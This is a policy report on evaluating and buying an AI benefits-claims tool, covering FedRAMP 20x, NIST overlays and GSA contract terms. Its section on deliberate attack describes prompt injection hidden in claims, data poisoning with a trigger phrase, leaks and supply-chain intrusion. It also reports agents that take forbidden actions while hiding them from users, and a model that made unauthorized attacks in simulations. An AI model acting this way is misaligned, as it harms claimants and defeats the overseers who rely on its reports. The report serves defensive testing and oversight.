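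Impact analysis (CM-04), also in the baseline, requires staff to work out what a change might do before they make it. NIST would expand the analysis to include the model's behavior, because even minor configuration changes could significantly alter that behavior. This would help with the claims tool, because a conventional security review might approve a new version of a software library that keeps the data just as safe but makes the tool worse at reading handwriting.

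NIST also proposes detecting unauthorized commands (SI-03(08)), a control that is not in the moderate baseline. The system would search incoming data for commands, much as websites look for attempts to slip database commands into a form. This should help against attacks written as computer commands, but less against a sentence like "this applicant meets every requirement", which could be an attack or a doctor's honest opinion.

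The control on quality metrics (SA-15(01)) is the closest the outline comes to addressing reliability. NIST does not expect an organization to deploy a model that misses the organization's own quality metrics. The suggested metrics mostly concern the training data and resistance to known attacks. Like OMB, NIST lets the organization choose the numbers.

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but in its January outline it moved the date to the quarter ending in June. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the predictive AI draft in the summer and the draft on agents by early fall, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST renamed the project on October 20 to use the term "super intelligence", but the latest text on the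 project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. Even then, organizations will be free to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

NIST's other project is less detailed. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes to aim for, to help organizations that use AI decide which outcomes to put first. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST stopped taking comments on January 30, 2026, held three working sessions in April and May, and had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. But *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's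 page under its new name, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". An agency that authorizes an AI tool now can borrow ideas from both drafts, but it has no finished federal list of AI controls to assess the tool against.

### How FedRAMP lets agencies reuse an assessment

The claims tool is probably a cloud service, which the vendor runs and the program uses over the internet. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor examines the service, FedRAMP reviews the evidence and lists the service in its marketplace, and agencies reuse the evidence. An official at each agency still has to sign an ATO, because the agency decides which staff get accounts, which databases the tool connects to and how much risk is acceptable. FedRAMP made this clearer in May 2026, when it began calling its own approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization".

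A certification may not cover everything the vendor sells. According to FedRAMP's change log, marketplace pages have since November described each certified service within a product. They also list the outside resources the product uses, and separate those FedRAMP has certified from those it hasn't. The claims program should look at both lists, since a small vendor may well rent its language model from another company.

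FedRAMP used to be slow. In late 2024 it was, by its own description, "a program operating in crisis" (FedRAMP, 2025). Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and only just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign of FedRAMP called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces long written descriptions of controls with Key Security Indicators, which measure security outcomes. For example, instead of writing a paragraph about how it makes employees confirm logins with a second device, a vendor might run a program that checks every account and reports any that lack this protection. Vendors must check the state of their automated systems at least once every three days.

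FedRAMP also prioritized some AI services over other products. It published the criteria in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the priority list in September. The second 20x pilot, at the moderate level, was open to prioritized AI services, companies that had passed the first pilot, and a few critical services such as compliance tools. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first pilot authorizations on March 6, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). In June, it put the 20x requirements into a single set of rules with four classes of certification (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

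Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted the certifications at the beginning of November:

| Class | Closest old level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | – |
| B | Low | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1, Perplexity | About 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT |
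| D | High | 0 | 0 |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. The claims tool would need Class C, because the program rated its system moderate. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the only one with a full Class C certification under 20x. A pilot certification keeps its pilot label until the vendor completes a package that meets all applicable rules. FedRAMP has warned vendors that it will revoke the certification if they don't make progress.

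### Slow paperwork or thin evidence

Delay can harm the people the rules are meant to protect. In the earlier example, caseworkers decided 3% of claims wrongly and the tool would reduce this to 1%. If that is right, each year spent waiting for an authorization leads to 20,000 more wrong decisions, and the wait produces no evidence about the tool's accuracy. The direct cost of an assessment is harder to judge because there are few firm public figures. In January 2026, FedRAMP sought comments on a proposal about reporting assessment costs.

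The paperwork may not be very good evidence of security either. In Nextgov/FCW's *Compliance theater is over* (2026), Hemant Baidwan, formerly the chief information security officer at the Department of Homeland Security, complained about vendors where one team writes the policies, another ships the code, and someone looks at the list of open weaknesses once a quarter. Baidwan now works for Knox Systems, which develops automated security platforms, so he has a commercial interest in the automated alternative.

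However, a simple test by FedRAMP supports his point. In July 2026, it emailed the security contacts of the services in its program to see whether anyone would answer. The providers of 652 services did, but those of ten certified services did not, even after several more emails and attempts by their agency customers to reach them. FedRAMP began revoking their certifications. A vendor can describe an excellent process for handling security reports even if nobody reads the reports. Only about 1.5% of the services failed the test, but a claims program that used one of them might have had nobody to contact about a leak.

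FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was blunter about vendors that are slow to fix their software when he spoke at an industry event on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to deal with known, exploitable flaws on the open internet within days. "I don’t want you in the federal marketplace", Waterman said of such companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). He added that they shouldn't be selling software to anyone, but he announced no new penalties.

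FedRAMP expects providers to begin reducing the risk from the most serious of these flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential impact. They don't always have to repair the flaw in that time and may instead, for example, make it unreachable from the internet. According to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, the rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. They apply to services certified under either the older process or 20x. Waterman's demand seems reasonable, since a quarterly review would be too slow to stop an AI agent that can find and exploit a flaw over a weekend.

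The opposite worry is that FedRAMP will certify products faster by requiring less. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* counts 61 Key Security Indicators at the moderate level, while FedRAMP's older moderate baseline had more than 300 controls. The comparison is not quite fair, because one indicator can cover several controls and a measurement is often better evidence than a written description. But checking whether encryption is on is easier to automate than judging whether an AI agent should be able to suspend payments. If vendors and agencies concentrate on what they can automate, they may spend less time on questions like the second one, which matter more for AI.

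Some of the new certifications are designed to require less evidence. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed letting agencies quickly try out cloud services for low-risk work based on outside security assessments. According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*, these could include SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit. That evidence seems sufficient for a tool that drafts meeting agendas, but not for one that reads a million medical files.

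The pilots are a better reason for concern. Will quotes FedRAMP as saying that agencies have already used pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this properly. Agencies were thus relying on products that hadn't yet met the full rules. Such wide use goes against a prediction in Nextgov/FCW's *Navigating FedRAMP 20x and the continuous compliance imperative* (2026) that agencies would avoid 20x products until they had standard guidance. Independent checking should become more thorough soon. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, providers must include every Key Security Indicator in an annual independent assessment.

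So far, FedRAMP 20x has not been hasty, taking more than 17 months from its announcement to the first Class A certification. FedRAMP opened Class C to applicants on August 31, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2026). Perplexity received its full certification about two months later, but it could have started preparing before applications opened. For patching, access and encryption, frequent automatic checks are probably better evidence than an annual document, provided that an independent assessor confirms they measure what they should. Which process the vendor went through makes little difference to the accuracy of the claims tool.

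Faster patching also creates a problem for AI tools in particular. Most fixes affect only the surrounding software, but a fix that changes the model or its instructions could also change its recommendations. A vendor that has two days to reduce a risk can't wait 19 working days for a reviewer to decide 299 new claims. The program could instead keep a private set of claims that its staff have already decided, and run the tool on them after every update. At its normal pace, the tool would process 299 claims in a little over half an hour, so staff could spot a sudden drop in accuracy before the next day's claims came in.

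## How is an AI tool tested against deliberate attack?

Running a private set of claims after each update would show whether the tool had become less accurate, but not how it handles a claim written to deceive it. In a reliability test, the program tests a random sample of claims to estimate how the tool will do on the rest. An attacker will instead choose a claim on which the tool fails, even if such claims are rare among honest ones.

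Suppose a firm files 5,000 claims a year for a fee, 1,500 of them for clients who don't qualify. It finds an instruction that, when hidden in a claim, always makes the tool recommend approval, and adds it to those 1,500 claims. At $12,000 each, the tool recommends $18 million a year in payments that the program does not owe. Its overall error rate rises by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a tool that was wrong on 0.8% of claims before would still be under a 1% limit. A random sample of 299 claims would have a 64% chance of containing none of the doctored ones.

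### Four ways to attack the claims tool

The firm's trick is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the claimant's documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Engineers stopped that attack by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text. They can't do the same here, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information. If the claims tool only makes recommendations, a hidden instruction can get a bad claim approved. If it is an agent that can open files and write letters, the instruction might also make it send one claimant's medical history to another.

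An attacker can instead poison the data the tool learns from. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* defines model poisoning as sabotaging or compromising a model during training. Suppose a corrupt clinic got several hundred false claims approved last year, all containing the same odd phrase, and the vendor retrains the tool on that year's decisions. The tool may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a valid claim. It would still pass a test on ordinary claims, because they don't contain the phrase.

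The tool could also leak data without anyone breaking into a server. An explanation written for one claimant might include details from another's file, or a model trained on old claims might repeat parts of them to someone who asks in the right way. The Department of Energy has built a testbed that measures how vulnerable models are to manipulation and leaks, so electric utilities and their suppliers can compare models before using them.

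Finally, an attacker could go through the vendor's own suppliers. For example, someone who broke into the company whose software turns scanned pages into text could change a test result before the model read it, and the agency's own systems would show nothing unusual. The intruder might even be an AI agent that nobody told to attack. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

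### Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. The results mean little unless the testers first state what kind of attacker they are imitating, because a tool that resists one kind may fail against another. A claimant can upload a few documents and sees one decision, perhaps months later. A firm that files claims sees thousands of decisions and can work out which wording succeeds. An employee of the vendor may be able to read or change the tool's instructions.

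Testers should usually get more information than the attacker they are imitating. Otherwise, a defense can look stronger than it is because the tester knew too little about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the old rule in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the defense's design and has plenty of computing power.

The program also has to list the forbidden outcomes in advance. For the claims tool, these might be recommending approval of a test claim that experienced staff have denied, revealing anything from another person's file, and (if it is an agent) suspending a payment without authority. Testers should check for these outcomes in the program's own records, because the tool's account of its actions may be false. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied a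 public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent took the forbidden action and its reply hid this from the user. A caseworker who reads only the tool's summary would miss such an attack.

A test should report how often each kind of attack succeeds, because an average alone doesn't show an agency which weakness to fix first. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by CAISI, NIST's center for advanced AI, describes attempts to make an agent do five things it shouldn't. These ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could open the way to almost any other attack, but it rarely stole a large amount of data.

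### Attacks that adapt to the defense

CAISI ran these tests in AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings covering office work, travel, workplace messages and banking. In each scenario, an agent gets an ordinary task and comes across a document or message that contains hostile instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks well. The strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time.

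Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, to check that the attacks didn't depend on details of the tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agency's systems. The earlier figure of 11% understated the agent's vulnerability because nobody had yet tried the right attacks.

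Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in 12 published defenses. Some of these defenses mark which text to trust, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate program to filter suspicious text, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For most of them, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers wrote programs that tried many attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to make new ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

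One defense, which marks the trusted text, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. In a smaller comparison, automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. An agency that tests only with software may therefore miss attacks that a creative person would find.

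These results are also why testers must return after a repair. If the vendor blocks the firm's hidden instruction and then replays it, the test shows only that this one instruction no longer works. The testers need to know what the vendor changed and need time to look for a way around it.

Models from 2026 resist fixed attacks much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examined a related problem, jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk a model into breaking its rules. It covered 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Simple disguises that didn't change from try to try almost never worked. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

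Prompt injection has become harder too. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 resisted hidden instructions better than any of its earlier models on an outside benchmark. But the model gave undesirable answers to openly harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, so an agency can't assume that progress against one kind of attack carries over to another.

### One try or a hundred

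If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). After 500 tries, the chance is over 99%. The filing firm gets 5,000 tries a year through its normal business.

Real tries are not fully independent, as several tests of Anthropic's models show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers tests by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation. The last column of the table below gives the success rate we would expect if the tries were independent.

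| Tested system | Success on one try | Success after more tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

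The measured rates are lower than those in the last column, probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed within a few tries in others. A tester therefore can't calculate the risk of 100 tries from the result of one, and has to make all 100. Even so, a vendor that reported only the 4.7% would leave out most of the risk.

Added safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 tries to 57.1%. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without the safeguards. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 0% success rate, but it would be of very little use to the claims program, since reading medical reports is not much like that kind of coding.

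The largest set of results comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Gray Swan ran it with support from AISI and several AI companies, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Participants also kept finding successful attacks at a fairly steady rate, so they would probably have found more in a longer competition.

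Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they couldn't adapt their attack over several exchanges with the agent. The models were mostly from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to the models an agency would buy today. The differences between models are more useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that these differences didn't consistently follow the models' capability, so an agency can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

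A program can limit how many tries an attacker gets, for example by sending a firm to investigators the first time staff find hidden text in one of its claims, but it can't stop the attacker from practicing elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker could therefore develop a method against a strong public model and then use it on the claims tool, where it might work on the first try. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, so a tester who reuses a library of attacks that beat weak models will learn very little about a strong one.

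### How capable an attacker to imitate

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) includes two cases of attackers using AI. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June, investigators described attackers who had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find versions that would escape detection. These attackers had automated the kind of adaptive testing that Nasr and colleagues recommend to defenders.

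Most real attacks still seem to exploit known weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI mainly makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because of cheap open models. An agency that installs patches promptly and requires a second login step can still stop many of them.

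However, the most capable models can now do more than exploit known weaknesses. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire small, weakly defended company network simulated by AISI. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

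GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, a single wrongful award of $12,000 would pay for 240 runs. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version's help with hacking, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, the UK's cyber agency responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

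Other tests suggest that the best-defended systems still had some margin of safety against AI attackers in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluation company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

A test of the claims tool should therefore include human attackers and an AI attacker with several hours and at least a few hundred dollars to spend. The AI could search the network for ways to reach the payment system, and write and refine thousands of deceptive claims. The most capable attacker would be a model that meets OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber risk. Such a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of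 attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A benefits program may not need to withstand that attacker on its own, but it should know whether it could. GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense, so two companies could both certify the tool as "resistant" after very different tests.

### What it proves when nobody gets in

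Suppose skilled testers attack the claims tool for a month, using the design documents and a good AI agent, and never cause a forbidden outcome. Nasr and colleagues argue that this would not prove the tool robust, because a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Most of the defenses they broke had passed their developers' own tests.

Reliability statistics don't help much with deliberate attacks. If 200 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the success rate for that kind of attack is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose at random from the testers' list. They need only one attack that works, and it may be one the testers didn't think of.

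The tests are still useful for comparing models. In the competition, attacks succeeded seventeen times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. Most models faced similar numbers of attackers, and the researchers think the differences mainly reflect the models. CAISI wants users to consider such results when they choose a model for an agent. Choosing the stronger model is worthwhile even though neither was perfect, because a filter that an expert can beat will still stop some careless fraudsters.

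The month of testing shows only that attackers with a certain amount of skill, access, time and money didn't find a way in. This is useful because most people who might try to cheat a benefits program have less of all four. But the result can go out of date even if the tool doesn't change. The Zero Energy network would have looked secure to anyone who had tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol. The program should record who attacked the tool and with which models, and test again when attackers have better models.

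### Limits built into the design

The program can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Ordinary software outside the model can check each action against fixed rules and block a forbidden one, even if an attacker has manipulated the model into attempting it. The program then doesn't have to anticipate every sentence that might mislead the model, but it must get the rules right and keep attackers from changing them.

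| Limit | Effect on the claims tool | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | It can open only the current claimant's file and can't change payments | Staff must write and update the rules, and the tool can't do useful jobs that the rules don't allow |
| Separating untrusted text | Claimants' documents can't trigger actions | In a system called CaMeL, fewer completed tasks (77% instead of 84%) and about 2.8 times as much text to process |
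| Approval for irreversible actions | A caseworker must confirm before it suspends a payment | About half an hour of staff time per action, if the caseworker reads the file |

Permissions are the easiest of these to add to an existing tool. A system called Progent checks every action an agent attempts against a list of rules. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Those attacks were fixed, though, like the ones that had made the 12 broken defenses look effective. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an attack designed specifically against Progent. In their tests, Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small, weak model and one handwritten type of attack, and they don't regard the question as settled.

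Separation requires more rebuilding. In the basic design, the part of the system that reads untrusted documents cannot act, and another part that never reads them directly decides which actions to take. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and ordinary code checks the labels before any action. In the tests behind the 77% figure, no attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded, but its developers showed that information could still leak indirectly. People can also defeat the labels by accident. If a caseworker pastes part of a claimant's letter into her own request, the system may treat the claimant's words as the caseworker's.

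Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. If the agent proposed 20,000 suspensions a year, proper review would occupy about five full-time caseworkers, which seems reasonable to avoid cutting off someone's income by mistake. The caseworker would need to see the original file, because a successful attack may also have altered the tool's summary. GAO lists human authorization for consequential actions among 16 policy options for AI used in cybersecurity. Another option is to restrict using AI in consequential functions if it acts on its own or gives unpredictable outputs, until someone has certified it. GAO doesn't recommend any particular option, but the reasons for these two apply just as well to an agent that can stop payments.

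These limits protect the payment system better than they protect the recommendation. The claims tool judges text written by people with a stake in the result, and a hidden instruction in that text could turn a denial into an approval without any forbidden action. The program could have one model copy specific items, such as dates and test results, from the documents into fixed fields, and have a second model make the recommendation from those fields alone. A hidden instruction could then at most put a false value in one of the fields. But the second model would also miss whatever doesn't fit a field, such as a doctor's description of how pain limits someone's day. Some honest claimants would probably lose their benefits, so the program would have to measure its wrongful denials again before adopting this design.

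## Who tests the tool, and what can the government make a vendor reveal?

The result of this testing may depend on who does it. The claims program could rely on the vendor, its own staff, a federal laboratory or an outside auditor.

| Tester | What it can see | Independence | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The whole tool, but few of the program's claims | None | Knows the tool, may not know benefits law | Make the sale |
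| Agency | All the claims, and as much of the tool as the contract allows | Moderate | Knows benefits law, often lacks AI specialists | Clear the backlog without a scandal |
| Federal laboratory | Models that developers submit | High | Strong in measurement | Develop methods that others can use |
| Outside auditor | Whatever its client opens to it | Depends on the client | Varies | Win repeat business |

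The vendor can find errors more easily than anyone else, but it has the least reason to report them. It can mislead the program without lying, by testing ten versions of the tool and reporting only the best result. The program's staff have nothing to sell, but a manager with a backlog of 100,000 claims also wants the tool to pass. A federal laboratory has no such stake, but it usually tests a general model without the vendor's product around it, and it has never seen the program's claims.

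If the vendor hires and pays an outside auditor, the vendor may also decide which findings the program gets to read. The program can avoid this by hiring the auditor itself. GAO and the inspectors general don't depend on the vendor for business either, but they usually begin their reviews after the tool is already in use.

The program would probably do best to divide the work. Its experienced caseworkers can choose the claims and decide the right answers, and a testing contractor with no financial stake in the sale can run them through the tool and do the statistics. The vendor then only has to provide access, but it may provide no more than its contract requires.

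### Why agencies struggle to test what they buy

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that officials at five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it, and that all five agencies had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Auditors examined 13 AI purchases, with 44 contracts and agreements, at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. They also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so its findings don't show how common each problem is across the government.

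VA's Automated Decision Support, which is supposed to get benefits to veterans faster, is the closest of the 13 to the claims tool. VA officials told GAO that they struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Such an agency may have excellent caseworkers and all the claims it needs, but not know what to ask the vendor to prove.

Haste can also limit the testing an agency can require. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. It couldn't meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it placed an order under an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials then found that they could not require the vendor to do further testing to improve the tool. In another case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, which the vendor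 had offered even though GSA had no requirement for one. Without a requirement, it is hard to decide whether the chatbot has failed a test.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers buying AI and encourages agencies to test a product before they sign a contract. According to GAO's summary, an agency that runs an independent evaluation should use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles the data in real use. This is stricter than M-25-21, OMB's memo on using AI, which lets some agencies give their test data to the vendor. If the program rents the tool as an online service, though, every test claim passes through the vendor's computers, so the program needs a contract term that bars the vendor from keeping those claims or training on them.

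NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Agencies could at least copy each other's tests and contract terms, and OMB wants them to use an online repository run by GSA to share what they learn. But GAO examined purchases at four agencies and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from them, because the agencies' policies didn't require it. All four agreed to GAO's recommendation to change those policies, but until they do, another office in a hurry could easily repeat FEMA's mistake.

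### What the GSA clause requires

VA officials told GAO that they would like standard government-wide contract language to help them hold vendors accountable for security. GSA has now written a standard clause (552.239-7001) for contracts that involve large language models. It took effect on October 19, 2026, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. Officials can also add the clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

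The June draft would have applied whenever a language model processed government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that "processed by" was ambiguous and could cover too much. The final version applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or other product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It doesn't apply to a contractor's internal use of AI, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

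The clause would cover the claims tool if the tool used a language model and the program bought it through GSA. It would not cover an older kind of statistical model that did the same job, even though M-25-21 treats the two alike and a wrongful denial harms the claimant just as much.

The table below combines the accounts of Will, Wiley Rein and the technology blogger Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

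| Subject | What the vendor must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Let the government run automated assessments of the tool as its users have it | Only "best efforts" to supply the means of testing |
| Harmful changes | Report within seven calendar days a material change that makes answers worse or more biased, or weakens safeguards | The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change |
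| New models | Offer the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | Only "reasonable efforts" |
| Violations | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Minor violations don't count |
| Agents' actions | Supply a summary of the steps an agent took and the sources it used | Only what the system records |
| Suspension | Stop when the government suspends use, which it may do at any time | None |

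The seven-day notice offers limited protection because the seven days start only when the vendor notices a problem. Suppose an update in March raises the claims tool's error rate from 1% to 3%, and the vendor notices in June. By then the tool has made about 5,000 extra wrong recommendations, and it makes another 400 if the vendor takes the full seven days to report the problem. A vendor that never checks the tool's accuracy on handwritten claims may have nothing to report. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm found, which would help staff decide which claims to review first.

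The right to test is therefore more valuable than the right to a notice. The government can test the product its staff use, with the settings it pays for, so the vendor can't substitute a score from a better configuration. The claims program could run its private set of claims through the live tool every week without waiting for the vendor to notice anything. But the clause refers to automated assessments, so if the program also wants people to attack the tool, it should put that permission in the contract.

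GSA asks for records of an agent's intermediate actions but sensibly adds that they are "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If an agent wrongly suspends a payment, the record may not show why, but it could show which files the agent opened and in what order, which is most of what an investigator needs to find other affected claimants.

The power to suspend the tool is also less useful if the program has nothing to replace it with. Suppose the program has kept only 50 of the 250 caseworkers it would need to read every claim properly. Without the tool, they could decide about 800 of the 4,000 claims that arrive each working day, and after a month another 64,000 people would be waiting. A manager might reasonably hesitate to suspend even a bad tool, so the program should decide how it would handle claims without the tool before it cuts its staff.

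### When the vendor doesn't control the model

Many vendors build on another company's model. If that company retires the model, the vendor only has to tell the agency within five business days of learning this and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement as soon as it is available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on November 30. A vendor that took the full five business days would have left its customers 54 days to test a replacement, and the vendor could not have extended the deadline.

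Vendors had complained about being responsible for other companies' models. Palantir, which sells data platforms that can run such models, asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, arguing that a platform provider can't answer for every aspect of how somebody else's AI behaves (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, the chipmaker, thought the draft could impose duties on someone who publishes a free model and never receives any government data. The PSC (2026), another contractors' group, also called these duties unworkable for developers who release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

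GSA mostly accepted Nvidia's argument. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but only has to make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

Palantir was right that it can't control another company's model. But the claims program usually has no contract with the model's developer, so if the tool's seller isn't responsible for the model, the program can't hold anyone accountable. The seller can at least choose a different model, test updates before passing them on, or refuse to promise an error rate it can't support. The compromise seems fair if agencies check what a vendor's best efforts consist of.

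### Unbiased by whose test?

The requirement that caused the most argument came from President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vought implemented the order that December through OMB memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

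The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that Vought told vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their models. Hickok (2026) criticized Vought's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for demanding too little scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation weakens any test, and the results are especially hard to check here because there is no agreed way to measure neutrality.

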